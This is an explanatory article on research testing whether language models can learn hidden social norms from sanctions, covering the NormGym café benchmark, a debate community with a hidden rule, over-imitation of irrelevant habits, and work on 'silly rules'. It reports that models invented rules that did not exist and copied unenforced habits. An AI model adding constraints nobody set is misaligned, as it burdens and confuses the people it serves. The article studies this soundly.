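A model can learn from its training data that people queue, but not that the customers of one café queue in a zigzag. It has to pick up such a rule on the spot, from what others do and how they react. Gillian Hadfield, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who studies how groups enforce rules, calls this ability normative competence. An agent that has it notices a sanction, works out which behaviour provoked it, and changes what it does next. In November 2026, Li and colleagues, including Hadfield, reported how well language models do this in NormGym.

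### A newcomer in a simulated café

NormGym has 50 hidden norms in four families:

- Access (12 norms) concerns where an agent may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure (11 norms) concerns how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) concerns the shape of the queue at a counter, which might run two squares to the right and then straight back.
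- Allocation (11 norms) concerns who gets what. Agents in orange shirts might have to sit in one corner and agents in green shirts in another.

Li and colleagues made the norms in NormGym arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training. But real local rules often have a reason, such as keeping a path clear for wheelchairs, so a newcomer can sometimes guess them. Arbitrary norms can't be guessed this way, so NormGym doesn't show how quickly models learn rules that make sense.

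The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café with five to nine scripted agents. It has errands to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. When anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal it reaches and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for a two-goal errand.

In the test that follows, the model keeps its final written guess about the norm but can't revise it. It runs three errands in the same café and three in another layout, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by luck. It can't score by standing still either, because joint success requires reaching both goals without any violations.

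| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Planner that ignores norms | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when given the norm, so it had more trouble learning the norm than following it. Scores fell only slightly in new layouts, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a safe route through the café. Four small open models had joint success rates between 0% and 3.3%.

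The 11-point difference between the top two models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could be due to chance. All the test errands for a norm depend on one learning phase, so each model's score rests on only 50 attempts at learning. Opus 5 did better with queueing norms, succeeding in 66.7% of errands against 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms, at 48.5% against 30.3%.

The human score of 88.0% is based on the best performance for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, about four people per norm, and Li and colleagues kept the best result. If each person had a 50% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would succeed about 94% of the time. The score shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but not how a typical person compares with Opus 5.

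Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement-learning programs from scratch, each for a million steps on a single norm. Joint success was only 8.0% or 12.7%, depending on the type of network. As with robots in crowds, a heavy penalty for mistakes led to inaction. The programs waited on more than half of their turns, and in about a fifth of errands they did nothing else. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached nearly every goal in the café but still seldom complied with the norm.

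### Learning only from one's own mistakes

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without incurring a penalty, but the model revised this belief only at step 96, when it incurred a penalty itself.

In NormGym, every violation brings an immediate sanction, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. The model may have lacked the information that sanctions were so reliable. But even if a community punished only one violation in ten, the chance that 173 violations would all go unpunished would be about one in 80 million.

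Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every model's stated belief against the true norm at every step, and human reviewers agreed with about 70% of a sample of those scores. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. The stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and incurring penalties. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

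The way NormGym presents penalties may explain part of this difference. When the model incurs a penalty, it is described in the prompt and added to the running record of violations. Another agent's penalty appears only as a small cross in the picture, which disappears at the next step. A model that can't reliably see the crosses can't treat their absence as evidence either. Li and colleagues could separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning by listing every agent's penalties in the text.

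An agent that learns mainly from its own penalties has to offend people before it learns what to avoid. In a care home, each lesson would involve offending a resident.

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Opus 5 still had the highest score, because an extra rule lowers the score only if it stops the agent from finishing or leads it to break the real norm. In a real building, unnecessary detours could slow the agent down and confuse people.

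### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues then tried to teach normative competence to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, which were variants from the same families. The training tasks were picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of choosing and judging.

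The model got better at each task, even with norms it had not seen. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But little of this carried over to the café. Joint success was 0% before training and 13.7% (7 of 51 errands) after the mixed training, which was the most effective. The model trained only to judge moves stayed at 0%, and none of the training made beliefs respond noticeably to what other agents did.

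These results show that a model can learn to recognise violations in prepared examples without learning to use that skill when it has to find the norm itself. They come from one small model, so training might still work with a stronger one.

### A debate with a hidden rule

A red cross is a clearer sanction than most people give. Someone who breaks a rule in an online forum, for example, may get no reply. In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, built a community that sanctions rule-breaking this way.

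Two agents run by GPT-5 Nano discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer run by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, can answer more questions correctly if they share their reasoning with it. They share it only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer gets 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion for each. It mostly watches at first and takes part more often over time.

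There are 48 norms. Some require an ordinary feature, such as a smiley face or exactly three paragraphs. Others require invented words, such as "klomble" at the end of a message or "drendal" in place of "and".

A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates hardly ever followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. But its instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others were unwilling to engage, with no mention of a norm. A person given those instructions who received "No response." might also try a friendlier tone before trying a star symbol. NormGym's prompt, by contrast, states that the model's goal is to infer the group's social norm. The model in the debate may therefore have failed because it wasn't looking for a hidden rule, rather than because it couldn't work one out.

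Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a second program that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit shows a model several transcripts and asks it to make the message consistent with their patterns.
- Infer + Edit has the model write down the rule, then edit the message to fit it.
- Contrastive has the model compare messages that follow the norm with the newcomer's unsuccessful ones.
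- Theory of Mind has the model estimate what each member believes the rule to be and how strongly that member enforces it.

All of them helped, but by very different amounts. Messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design overall, at 61%, although its prompt doesn't mention a rule. In this community, matching the others' style was often enough to follow the norm.

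The type of norm also mattered. Modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61% of the time, but those that required an exact count only 17% of the time. The counting failures could include both models that didn't discover that "true" must appear exactly twice and models that discovered it but lost count. Some results are hard to attribute to reasoning about norms. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

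The Contrastive module had an additional handicap because its editing prompt requires plain text without special characters, while many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji.

### Habits copied along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced. One member might always use a star symbol and another the word "velmish", while the norm was to include a lightning bolt. A competent newcomer would use the lightning bolt and ignore the personal habits.

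The modules instead tended to copy everything, and those that followed the norm best also copied irrelevant habits the most. Many reproduced these habits more often than they followed the norm. In the lightning-bolt community, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish". The designs that compared behaviour with sanctions copied somewhat less than the others.

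A newcomer that uses all four markers always gets a reply, so it never finds out which one mattered. It could find out by leaving out one marker at a time, which would take at most four messages. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should likewise consider whether the community would have sanctioned the same message without a particular feature.

Copying is a reasonable precaution, though, when it has no drawback. To test whether the models would stop copying when it had a serious drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A sonnet takes up about 110 words, more than half the limit. Both the newcomer and the module were given the limit.

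Accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply with almost every design and model. Both fell by more than 50% with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the community's habits and ran out of room under the word limit for the answer and the norm. This is the most likely explanation, but they infer the copying from the drop. Long sonnets could also have made a small symbol harder to spot in the transcripts. The word limit is also a different penalty from a sanction, because nobody in the community objected to the copied habits.

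People also copy unnecessary actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* explains that this can be useful because children who copy everything pick up conventions and rituals whose purpose they couldn't discover by themselves. Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike the models, are selective, and cite an experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of over-imitation among both children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. None of these experiments put people in the debate community, so how much people would copy there is unknown.

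### Why the two tests seem to disagree

NormGym includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that brought no sanctions, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still had 100% joint success on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

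Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, while Li and colleagues counted violations and unfinished errands. Under Li and colleagues' measure, a newcomer that paused after every move could still get a perfect score. Some of the habits were also easy to ignore. For example, when everyone used the same exit, the newcomer's task specified which door to use.

Sanctions were easier to interpret in the café because a red cross followed one particular move, whereas "No response" followed a whole message, any feature of which could have prompted it. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the models in the debate modules, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered.

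The instructions differed as well. Direct Edit's prompt asks for a message that matches the patterns in the transcripts, so a model that copies a star is following instructions. Copying in that design is therefore poor evidence that models can't tell norms from habits. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind results are better evidence because those prompts ask for the hidden norm.

The results also conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the two remaining norms, both of which banned using a door. On one of them, it wrongly inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' pauses. Opus 5 made a similar mistake when it invented rules. Strong models can apparently follow a norm despite others' irrelevant habits, yet still hold false beliefs about what the community requires. Researchers could measure how much models copy by running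 the same model in both settings and counting copied habits separately from violations.

### Silly rules

A newcomer can't identify norms by their usefulness, because many norms aren't useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A dress code is a silly rule in this sense, while a speed limit is an important one because it makes other people safer. A silly rule may not seem silly to the people who follow it.

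The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. A machine that learned arrow-making by keeping only the useful steps would leave out most of this and break the community's norms. One man makes long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock his arrows, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, which is the evidence that these practices are norms.

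Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help a group because they show whether its members still enforce rules. In their simulations, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members punish violations of important rules, and each member has to estimate that share. Seeing one person fail to punish lowers an estimate of 60% to 59% if it rests on the equivalent of 50 observations, but to 40% if it rests on the equivalent of two, and the member may then leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules provide more observations, and a member loses nothing when somebody breaks one.

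When members' confidence in enforcement had been shaken and silly rules were easy to enforce, about 75% of the groups with many silly rules survived 250 time steps. They kept about half their members on average, while groups with few silly rules lost most of theirs even if they survived. When most members really had stopped punishing violations, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members were already confident about enforcement, the additional rules were only a burden.

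These simulated members knew the rules from the start. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested whether silly rules also help agents that have to learn the rules, in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Groups of eight agents, trained by reinforcement learning, collected 24 kinds of berries. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when every further berry became worth 1 point instead of 4. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

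In other groups, eating the poisonous berry gave an agent a mark that the others could see, and they could earn points by punishing marked agents. Some of those groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Agents in these groups learned to avoid the poison better and less often punished agents that had done nothing wrong. But punishment reduces reward, and these groups earned a higher total reward only in the middle stages of training. The agents were small neural networks and the simulation decided which behaviour to mark, so any benefit for groups of language-model agents can be inferred only by analogy.

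Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw two lessons for AI systems. An agent should expect silly rules to vary more from place to place than important ones, because a silly rule can change for no reason. And if it can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. A care robot that has to reach a resident who has fallen should take the shortest route, even if the residents always walk clockwise.

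They leave open whether machines should also help enforce silly rules. If many agents in a community neither follow nor enforce silly rules, people there may have fewer chances to see whether their neighbours still enforce the important ones.
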